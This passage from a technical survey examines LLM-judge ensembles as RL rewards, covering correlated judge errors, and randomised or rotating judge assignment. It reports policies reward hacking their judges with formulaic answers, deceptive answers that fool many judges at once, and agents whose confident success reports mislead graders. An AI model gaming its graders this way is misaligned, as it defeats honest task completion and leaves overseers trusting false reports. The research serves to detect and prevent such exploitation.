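The winning pair stayed in first place. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair lost its lead over DeepSeek alone, so its advantage depends on the grader.

Other results make the benefit of dropping less certain. On 1,000 of the test prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no dropping, 0.273 when the threshold removed 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%. Removing 14% may discard too much of the signal. But it would be strange if removing 2% did harm and removing 5% helped, so some of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. When Liu and colleagues dropped disputed answers but used a plain average for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini,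 the score was only 0.295. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputed answers, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without dropping.

The disputes show why averaging can go wrong. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the answers that the rule dropped. In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The average, about 3.5, would have made a clear violation look like a decent answer. Because GPT-4o-mini almost always gave the higher rating in these disputes, taking the minimum would be almost the same as using DeepSeek alone for them.

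The second judge was fairly cheap. A run of 6,400 answers cost $4.46 in judge fees, $3.47 for DeepSeek and $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. The same run with the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42, and the policy scored 0.335. Using two judges roughly doubled the wait for each batch of scores, from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds, because the system called them one after the other.

### Four judges and a late collapse

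Liu and colleagues trained for only 100 steps, which may be too short for a policy to find what both judges miss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but for much longer, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The judge read the problem and the solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was log p, where p is the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

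When the judge used the policy's current weights, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers. When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or stating that it was the only logical conclusion, and the judge tended to mark them correct.

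Rentschler and Roberts then averaged log p over four judges: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found formulaic solutions, and this time most of the judges gave them high scores.

The averaging rule was already stricter than a plain mean. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.31, whereas the plain mean is 0.75. One very low score would therefore have greatly reduced the policy's reward. The panel did have weaknesses. One member shared the policy's weights, and accuracy had already begun to decline in a shorter run with SmolLM3 as the only judge.

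Giving the judge some correct answers worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts again used the policy as its own judge, but included the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. When they included the true answer for only 1% of problems, accuracy fell slightly but did not collapse.

The size of the rewards may explain why so few answers were enough. A judge that can see the true answer might give a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being right and a correct one 99%, so their rewards differ by 6.9. On a problem where the policy has learned to fool the judge, all the probabilities might lie between 95% and 99%, so the rewards differ by at most 0.04. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences kept their size, and one problem with a known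 answer could outweigh more than a hundred without one. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would remove most of this advantage, so 1% might not be enough. Nobody has tested whether it is enough with standard GRPO, or combined known answers with a panel of judges.

### What an average leaves out

These results suggest that an ensemble delays over-optimisation while the policy is exploiting errors that only some judges make. Once the policy finds answers that nearly all of them overrate, averaging may only make the reward less noisy, so a smooth reward curve is no longer evidence of progress. The spread of the scores is a better warning sign. Growing disagreement, which Coste and colleagues saw when optimising the mean score, suggests that the policy is exploiting particular judges, but steady agreement can accompany either real improvement or an error that every judge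 shares.

Averaging also hides which score is driving the reward. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on the sum of three scores, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Within five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Each score was accurate, and the scores did not conflict because they measured different things, but adding them let gains in format and length, which were easier to earn, make up for the loss in correctness.

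If two judges rate one answer 3 and 3 and another 1 and 5, both answers have the same average, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) identifies this equal treatment of reliable and unreliable scores as a cause of reward hacking. Designers can use disagreement between judges to identify which scores to distrust, and this is often more useful than a slightly more precise average.

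When judges disagree about an answer, the best response depends on which judge is usually right. Dropping the answer is safest if either could be wrong. But Gupta and Joshi report that in one study most of the answers verifiers disagreed on were incorrect, and penalising such answers makes more sense than giving them a neutral reward. Dropping disputed answers would also remove the cases in which only one judge had noticed something dangerous, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

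Designers with a limited number of ground-truth checks could use some of them on disputed answers, where the judges' scores are least reliable. Others need to go to randomly chosen answers, including those on which every judge agrees. In the example with five judges, answer C was wrong, but its scores differed by only one point, so a search for disagreement would have missed it.

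## When the judges share the same mistakes

A panel of judges is less precise than its size suggests if its members tend to misjudge the same answers. The panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average score would be as precise as the panel's.

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the formula from the earlier worked example gives their average score (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the error variance of a single judge. For m independent judges, the ratio would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number,

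m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For nine judges with r = 0.39, the denominator is about 4.1 and the effective number of judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. In the worked example, one known judge left a false gain of 17.7 points. Averaging nine independent judges would reduce it to 5.9, but averaging nine judges with this correlation would reduce it only to 12.0.

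### How many judges a panel is worth

The nine-judge figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the most common choice among 100 human annotators.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A simulated panel whose judges had the same individual weaknesses but voted independently was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. With one exception, more sophisticated voting methods, such as weighting the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between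 the real and simulated panels. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a plain vote on another.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. When all nine judges were wrong, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

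Other panels show a similar loss:

| Panel and task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit with more such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each, general preferences | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| The same ten judges, safety preferences | 10 | 0.27 | 2.89 | 3.7 |
| Three frontier models from three companies, general preferences | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
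| Six frontier and five open-weight models, general preferences | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 5.3 |
| Seven models with three prompts each, product listings | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The middle four rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which judges chose the better of two answers. The three frontier models in the fourth row, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to make mistakes on the same questions.

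A larger effective number doesn't always mean better decisions. Those three frontier models had the smallest effective number in the table, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. The formula measures how much averaging reduces the panel's noise and doesn't account for how accurate the judges are.

The effective number can rise while the panel gets worse. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the correct labels on pairs of answers where judges with a strong position bias already supported the other answer. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the panel's strongest majorities were right. An average over all pairs of judges can hide a group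 that makes the same mistakes when the remaining judges disagree with it.

### What judges from different families add

The product-listing panel in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of what a second or third model adds. One model from each of seven families, run with three prompts, judged whether a product description supported a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, three prompts for one model are equivalent to 1.46 independent judges, and three models with one prompt each are equivalent to 1.79.

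Combining different models also improved accuracy more than giving one model different prompts. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts and 91.8% for three models with one prompt each. Nine judges from three families averaged 93.7%, and all 21 judges together reached 95.2%, about three points above the best single judge.

This panel clearly beat its best member, unlike the nine judges of sentence pairs, probably in part because product claims have more definite answers. When an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts, none was wrong, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. The evaluation also favours the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without individual review because the panel agreed with the program that generated them. An audit found about 2% of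 those labels wrong.

Since each family contributed only one model, the comparison shows the benefit of using different models instead of different prompts, but not that the models need to come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

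Mixing models of different ability reduced the correlation between their errors more than mixing models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. But the smaller models were much less accurate, so while adding them makes the errors more varied, they may outvote better judges.

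All these figures come from fixed outputs that no policy had optimised against the panel. They measure how often judges share mistakes on ordinary answers, but training against the panel may produce answers that exploit those mistakes.

### Training towards a shared blind spot

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a language model that learned from its own judgements. The policy, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It had to answer in a fixed format without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model then judged each answer without seeing the correct one.

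In each of two rounds, the policy gave four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou paired answers the judge had accepted with answers it had rejected, then trained the policy on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. A hidden audit checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the known correct answers. The audit's results were not shown to the judge or used in training.

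The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers, with its false-positive rate rising from 0.65 to 0.89 on a subset of 128 questions. A change in the judge's weights therefore doesn't explain the higher pass rate. The wrong answers that the frozen copy accepted had become shorter and looked well organised, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

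A control run used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

Zhou then gave the policy's answers to judges not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

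| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy had trained only against its own verdicts, but its new errors also misled judges from two other model families. The unanimous panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. On 255 questions, all three judges accepted the policy's wrong answer after training but had not all accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

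The individual rates show why the effective number of judges would have been a poor warning. If the three judges had decided independently, they would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. They actually accepted 44% and 55%, so the part due to correlation shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, even though the panel got worse. Most of the damage came from each judge becoming more likely to accept wrong answers, which a correlation measured before training can't predict.

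Training directly against the unanimous panel did not prevent the problem, because it rewarded the policy for finding wrong answers that all three judges would accept. Over three runs on a set of 128 questions, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. A larger Qwen model that was not used in the reward also accepted wrong answers much more often.

### Why voting cannot reject what every judge accepts

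Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to an answer's plausibility. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. This probability never falls as s rises, and for a given s the judges' verdicts are independent.

An aggregation rule is monotone if changing one judge's vote from "reject" to "accept" can never make the panel reject an answer that it would otherwise have accepted. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone. For any monotone rule that accepts an answer when every judge does:

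1. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, no judge becomes less likely to accept them.
2. Because extra votes to accept never count against an answer, the panel doesn't become less likely to accept them either.
3. The panel's probability of accepting is at least q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s), the probability that every judge accepts. If each of these approaches 1, so does their product.

If three judges each accept a certain kind of wrong answer 95% of the time, a majority rule accepts it 99% of the time and a unanimity rule 86%. If training raises each judge's rate to 99%, even the unanimity rule accepts it 97% of the time.

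Even in less extreme cases, requiring unanimity helps less when the judges find the same wrong answers plausible. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of all wrong answers. If their verdicts were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. But suppose each judge accepts 20% of the less plausible half and 80% of the more plausible half. If their verdicts are independent within each half, all three accept (0.2³ + 0.8³)/2, or 26%, of wrong answers.

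Penalising disagreement and dropping disputed answers are not monotone rules, because one more vote to accept can create a dispute. But they also fail when every judge accepts a wrong answer, as with answer C in the earlier example of five judges.

Panels may still be useful despite the proof. A panel may reject a wrong answer that fools only some of its members, and a policy may never find one that fools them all. The proof also depends on every judge responding to plausibility. A program that compares an answer with the correct number does not, so adding its veto would remove the problem.

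### Making the judge answer first

A judge can also avoid the problem by working out its own answer before it uses the policy's answer. Suppose it commits to an answer without being influenced by the policy's, then accepts only if the two match. When the policy's answer is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

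false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy,

where solving accuracy is the share of these questions that the judge answers correctly by itself. The actual rate is usually lower, because two solvers can both be wrong and give different answers.

Zhou compared two judge prompts on 128 questions, using the same Qwen model and the trained policy's answers. The first told the judge to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if unsure, but did not require it to write its own answer first. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its solution before comparing. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong ones.

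The model solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so an independent judge could have had a false-positive rate of at most about 7%. The first judge's rate was 71.9%, which is strong evidence that seeing the policy's answer influenced its verdicts, even though the judge had been told to solve the problem.

Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same way. Its false-positive rate was 3.5% when it had to answer first. Hiding the policy's answer from the Qwen judge until the judge had solved the problem also worked. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

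When this hidden-answer check supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The check prevented two rounds of training from inflating the score, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The experiment's conditions favoured this method. The policy answered only 20% of the questions correctly because it could not reason at length, while the same model could solve 93% when used as a judge, so designers could have trained the policy on the judge's solutions. The method is harder to apply where it would be most useful, on problems that neither the policy nor any available judge can reliably solve.

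In a test on programming problems, the effect of having the judge write its own solution first depended on the judge's ability. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge's verdicts determined which one was selected. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between the pass rate it reported and the true pass rate of the selected programs fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the judge, writing a solution first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong.

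### How far the self-play results apply

The size of the inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am.

Since f is at most 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. For the policy that could not reason at length, this limit was 79 percentage points, and training produced a gap of nearly 74. In a separate run, the policy could reason before answering and its initial accuracy was 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points. After training it was about 9. The larger gap therefore comes from a restriction that few designers would impose, though the same risk would arise with a capable policy on problems it usually gets wrong.

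Even with the restriction, inflation did not always occur. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the policy and the judge. In three of five runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two showed no significant inflation.

The study has one author, and its main training experiments used grade-school mathematics and policies with at most 14 billion parameters. The training runs were short and did not use GRPO. Having the judge answer first also requires a final answer that a program can match. An essay has no single correct wording, so a judge's own essay would be a poor standard for judging another. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but has not tried this.

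### More opinions or different evidence

A second judge usually evaluates the same evidence as the first. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, measured how much additional judges help when that evidence is a record of an AI agent using a computer. They collected 1,019 attempts at tasks in web browsers, desktop programs and mobile apps, and human reviewers decided whether each had succeeded. The researchers then tested 27 vision-language models, which can read text and screenshots, as judges.

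The best judge was right 89.7% of the time. A majority vote of the top three was only about a percentage point more accurate, because the three tended to misjudge the same attempts. Yet on about 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right.

The 99% figure can make the pool seem more useful than it is. Every verdict was either "success" or "failure", so a pool of one judge that always returned "success" and another that always returned "failure" would contain the correct verdict every time, with no indication of which one it was. The figure does show that the judges were rarely all wrong together. Using the correct minority verdicts would require other evidence about when the majority is wrong.

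The judges also accepted failed attempts about three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues traced much of this to the agent's own account of its work. Removing the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while varying which screenshots the judges saw changed it by less than half a point. An agent that confidently reports success could therefore mislead many judges at once, because they all rely heavily on text that it wrote.

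A verifier that consults another source may not share this weakness. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for an agent that stores its answers and reuses them later. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered factual questions and graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, so those answers could enter its memory as good examples.

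The researchers had three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 regrade 300 stored answers, and also tested a verifier that looked up outside evidence. The first column of the table shows how closely each check's errors followed the errors in the original grades. A useful check should have a low figure there and a high figure in the second column. The last column shows how well the stored scores correlated with the truth after the check had lowered suspicious ones. The correlation was 0.22 before correction.

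| Check | Correlation with the original errors | Correlation with correctness | Stored scores' correlation with correctness after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-5.4 model | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Mean of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Verifier using outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Even when the researchers used the correct answers to find the best way to combine the three judges, the combined score had a correlation of only 0.42 with correctness. When all three judges agreed, they were right 21% of the time. That figure is low partly because the memory held few correct answers. Only 15 of the 144 answers that Claude had marked as correct were actually correct.

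Asadolahi and colleagues also derived how much a new check can correct. Let b be the error in the original grade, and write the new check's error as βb + η, where η is unrelated to b. If designers move the stored grade towards the new score by the best possible amount, the share of the original error variance that they remove is

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + Var(η)/Var(b)),

for β below 1. Suppose the unrelated part has one fifth of the original variance. A check with β = 0.1 can remove 80% of the error variance, but one with β = 0.8 can remove only 17%. If β is 1 or more, the new check fully repeats the original error, and moving towards its score can't help. Averaging several judges can reduce η, but it leaves β unchanged if they all repeat the original error to the same degree.

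The comparison has two weaknesses. All three regrading models came from OpenAI, so a more varied panel might have done better. For factual questions, outside evidence may contain the answer, which makes the verifier close to a ground-truth check. The experiment shows the value of such evidence where it exists, but we can infer little from it about tasks where nobody can look up the answer.

A second experiment used weaker evidence. The agent wrote database queries, and a program flagged a query if it failed to run, returned an empty result where the question expected an answer, or contained a name that was not in the question. None of these checks required knowing the correct query. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong, compared with about 46% of all stored queries, although the program missed many errors. Lowering the stored grades of flagged queries raised the agent's average accuracy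 over two runs from 54.0% to 56.9%.

The agent's weights stayed fixed in both experiments, so it had little chance to learn to evade the checks. A policy trained against the database checks might learn to write queries that run and return believable results but answer the wrong question. Evidence from outside the policy's own text makes some kinds of deception harder, but training can still exploit errors that an incomplete check misses.

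## Assigning judges at random and rotating them

Scoring every answer with five judges takes about five times as much compute as scoring it with one. Designers can get the same average reward from a single call by drawing one judge at random for each answer, provided the policy can't predict which judge will score the answer.

### Why a random draw matches the average

Suppose judge j would give answer y to prompt x the score r_j(x, y), and the designers draw judge j with probability p_j. If the draw doesn't depend on the answer, the expected reward is

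r̄(x, y) = Σ p_j r_j(x, y),

which is the weighted mean of the pool. Basic reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by ∇log π(y | x), the direction that makes the answer more likely. That term doesn't depend on the draw, so averaging over the draws gives

E[r_J ∇log π(y | x)] = E[r̄(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)],

where J is the judge drawn. The expected update is therefore the same as if the whole pool had scored every answer.

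Drawing a judge at random adds noise to the reward, with variance Σ p_j (r_j − r̄)². In the earlier example, five judges gave the wrong answer B scores of 10, 10, 10, 4 and 3. If each judge is equally likely to be drawn, B's average reward is 7.4, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The correct answer A averages 7.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Training would still favour B, as it does when the reward is the mean of all five scores. A random draw can't reproduce the minimum or a penalty for disagreement, because one score per answer doesn't show whether the judges disagree.

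For a fixed number of judge calls, a random draw can be less noisy than a full panel because it spreads the calls over more answers. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked this out for benchmarks, where the aim is to measure a model's average score. Let σ_β² be the variance between a model's answers to one question, σ_γ² the variance in how strict the judges are, and σ_ε² the remaining noise. With K judges and B calls per question, these sources contribute the following variance to the score on a question:

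| Assignment | Variance |
|---|---|
| All K judges score each answer | (Kσ_β² + σ_ε²)/B |
| One random judge scores each answer | (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²)/B |
| Judges take answers in a fixed cycle | (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/B |

The random draw beats the full panel if σ_γ² is less than (K − 1)σ_β². With five judges, this was true for Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of 80 conversations, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers to the same question hardly varied in quality. The cycle was at least as good as either alternative, because every judge scores equally often and their differences in strictness cancel. With five calls per question, it had 27–40% less variance than the random draw. Designers can do the same in training by giving each judge an equal share of a batch in shuffled order, so the policy still cannot predict its judge.

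### How the policy can get the choice back

The equality fails if the policy's input reveals which judge was drawn. The policy can then tailor its answer to that judge, and its best average reward is Σ p_j max_y r_j(x, y). This is at least max_y Σ p_j r_j(x, y), the best average reward it can get without that information. In the earlier table of false gains, announcing the judge raised the gain from 7.9 to 17.7 points when errors were independent. A rubric or formatting instruction that only one judge uses can identify the judge as clearly as its name.

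Even a weak clue about which judge will grade an answer can let the policy exploit that judge. Suppose a trick gains 3 points from one judge and loses 4 from another. If both judges are equally likely, the trick loses half a point on average, and training discourages it. But it gains points on average whenever the first judge's probability exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If that judge grades 60% of coding tasks and 40% of essays, the policy can learn to use the trick only on code.

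Choosing the judge by hashing the task's ID has a similar weakness. The policy can't influence the choice, but a task gets the same judge every time it comes up, so over repeated passes through the data the policy can learn which trick works on which task. Drawing a judge at random each time prevents this.

If each retry draws a new judge, retrying also lets the policy choose its grader. The draw should therefore stay fixed for the whole episode, including any resubmission or restart after a crash.

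### One judge for each group

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it matters whether those answers share a judge. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and a strict judge gives eight of them a 6 while a lenient judge gives the other eight an 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1, so half the answers get an advantage of about +1 and half get about −1, only because different judges scored them. If one judge scored all 16, every advantage would be zero.

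In Zhu and colleagues' figures for real judges, the variances for Qwen's answers were 0.27 between answers, 0.95 between judges and 1.49 for the remaining noise. Real differences between answers would therefore make up about 10% of the variance within a group if each answer had its own random judge, and 15% if all the answers shared one. The true improvement may be larger, because some of the remaining noise comes from judges being strict about particular questions, and that also cancels when the answers share a judge.

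If training only subtracts the group mean, both arrangements give the same expected update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for random checks on answers in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They show that checking whole groups instead of single answers changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. The equality no longer holds if training also divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does.

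For example, suppose 15 of a group's 16 answers are identical, and the other uses a trick that gains 40 points from one judge in five but loses 5 from each of the others. The trick gains 4 points on average, so training on the mean would reinforce it. If the designers instead draw one judge per group, the trick's normalised advantage is +3.75 when they draw the judge it fools and −3.75 otherwise. This averages −2.25 because normalisation here removes the size of the gain or loss and keeps only its sign, which makes the draw something like a majority vote.

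That helps when one judge's extreme score is a mistake but does harm when it is right. If four judges slightly prefer a dangerous answer and the fifth marks it down by 40 points, the mean discourages the answer but the normalised draw reinforces it. In real groups the other answers also differ, which weakens both effects.

### Judges that take turns

Rotation uses one judge for a stretch of training and then replaces it. During that stretch, all the policy's rewards come from the current judge and push it towards that judge's errors, even if it is never told which judge is in use. Very short turns have much the same effect as drawing judges at random, while long turns make the policy train against a series of single judges.

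A simple model shows what determines the result. Let p be the share of answers that use a trick, and measure its progress by the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the log-odds rise by a per step while the judge that the trick fools is in charge, and fall by b per step under any other judge. With k judges and turns of T steps, one full cycle changes them by

T[a − (k − 1)b].

If a is 0.03 and b is 0.01, a pool of five judges gradually eliminates the trick, while a pool of three lets it grow. The length of the turns determines how common the trick becomes in the meantime, but not whether it eventually dies out. A trick that starts in 1% of answers reaches 4% after a turn of 50 steps and 80% after a turn of 200. If training ends right after the 200-step turn, the finished policy uses the trick in most of its answers.

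The other judges protect against a trick only if they mark it down. If they neither reward nor penalise it, b is zero and training does not remove the trick after the judge that rewards it rotates out. The policy can then pick up a new trick from each judge and keep them all. Real learning rates also vary, and a trick that has become rare may take a long time to disappear because the policy seldom produces it.

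The faster a trick earns rewards, the shorter each judge's turn must be. By the earlier estimate from the loophole experiments of Lyu and colleagues, a trick that initially earns three rewards per step could take hold in as few as 30 steps. Turns of 20 steps would end before that, but if the judge returns before the policy has unlearned the trick, the policy could finish learning it in the second turn.

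Tricks that work only on old judges become useless once those judges are permanently retired, but this requires a steady supply of new judges. It also fails when a trick works on the new judges too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write deceptive answers that also scored well on common benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Replacing one judge with another gives little protection against such answers.

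The nearest evidence on changing judges over time comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which simulated repeated training with a new reward model in each round. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models came closer to the reference model used as the ground truth, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve. A restart discards any tricks the policy has learned, which rotation alone does not. Because the reward models improved between rounds, the experiment doesn't show the effect of rotating equally flawed judges.

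### Committing to a lottery

Game theory describes the difference between hiding and announcing a draw. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this game, where the first number in each pair is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
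| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up because it gives a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower then plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play Down at random just over half the time, without revealing which move was drawn. Right is still the follower's best response, and the leader gets almost 2.5 on average.

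If the follower sees the lottery's outcome before moving, it plays Left after Up and Right after Down. An even lottery then gives the leader only 1.5, and no lottery does better than committing to Down. Designers who announce each judge are in the same weaker position as this leader.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best lottery to commit to is also the best strategy when both sides move at once. The side that commits therefore loses nothing by publishing the probabilities, as long as the outcome of the draw stays hidden. The same theory can be used to work out how often to use each judge. Suppose one trick gains 30 points from judge 1 and nothing from judge 2, while another gains nothing from judge 1 and 10 from judge 2. Always using judge 2 leaves a false gain of 10, and drawing the two judges equally often leaves 15. Drawing judge 1 a quarter of the time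 reduces the gain to 7.5 for either trick, so occasional use of the more exploitable judge helps.

### When a randomised rule beats a fixed one

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with two equal groups, one qualified and one not. Imitating a qualified person lowers an unqualified person's utility by 0.5, and being accepted raises it by 1. If a fixed rule accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified people imitate the qualified ones, so the rule accepts everybody and is right half the time, which is the best any fixed rule can do.

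Now suppose the rule accepts everyone who looks qualified and half of those who don't. Imitation raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so they gain nothing by it. The rule is right about all the qualified people and half the others, so its accuracy is 75%.

A fixed rule can sometimes match this by setting a higher standard. Suppose applicants have scores from 1 to 100, anyone with at least 50 is qualified, and each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A threshold of 52 then accepts all the qualified applicants and no one else, because someone with 49 would need three more points and would gain nothing after counting the effort. Randomisation improves accuracy when no such threshold exists, for instance because even the highest score is easy to fake. It can also spare qualified people with scores of 50 or 51 the effort of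 reaching 52.

The randomised rule is hard to maintain because it stops people from imitating the qualified. Once nobody imitates them, the designer could raise accuracy from 75% to 100% by accepting only those who look qualified. But if people expected this, they would start imitating again and accuracy would fall to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that, for the cost functions they study, the designer faces the same temptation whenever a randomised rule beats every fixed one. They suggest limiting the designer to noisier information, since that is easier to stick to than a promise to ignore good information.

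Designers of training runs may be similarly tempted to use a single judge if random assignment has kept tricks rare and tests on recent answers show that judge to be the most accurate. Using it alone would again reward the policy for learning to exploit its errors.

### When announcing the draw helps

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) identifies a setting in which secrecy does harm. An adversary picks a sequence of people, each of whom can change their data in a limited number of ways, and a learner must classify them one by one. The learner draws each classification rule at random from a published distribution. The adversary chooses the next person before the draw, but that person may respond before or after learning the result.

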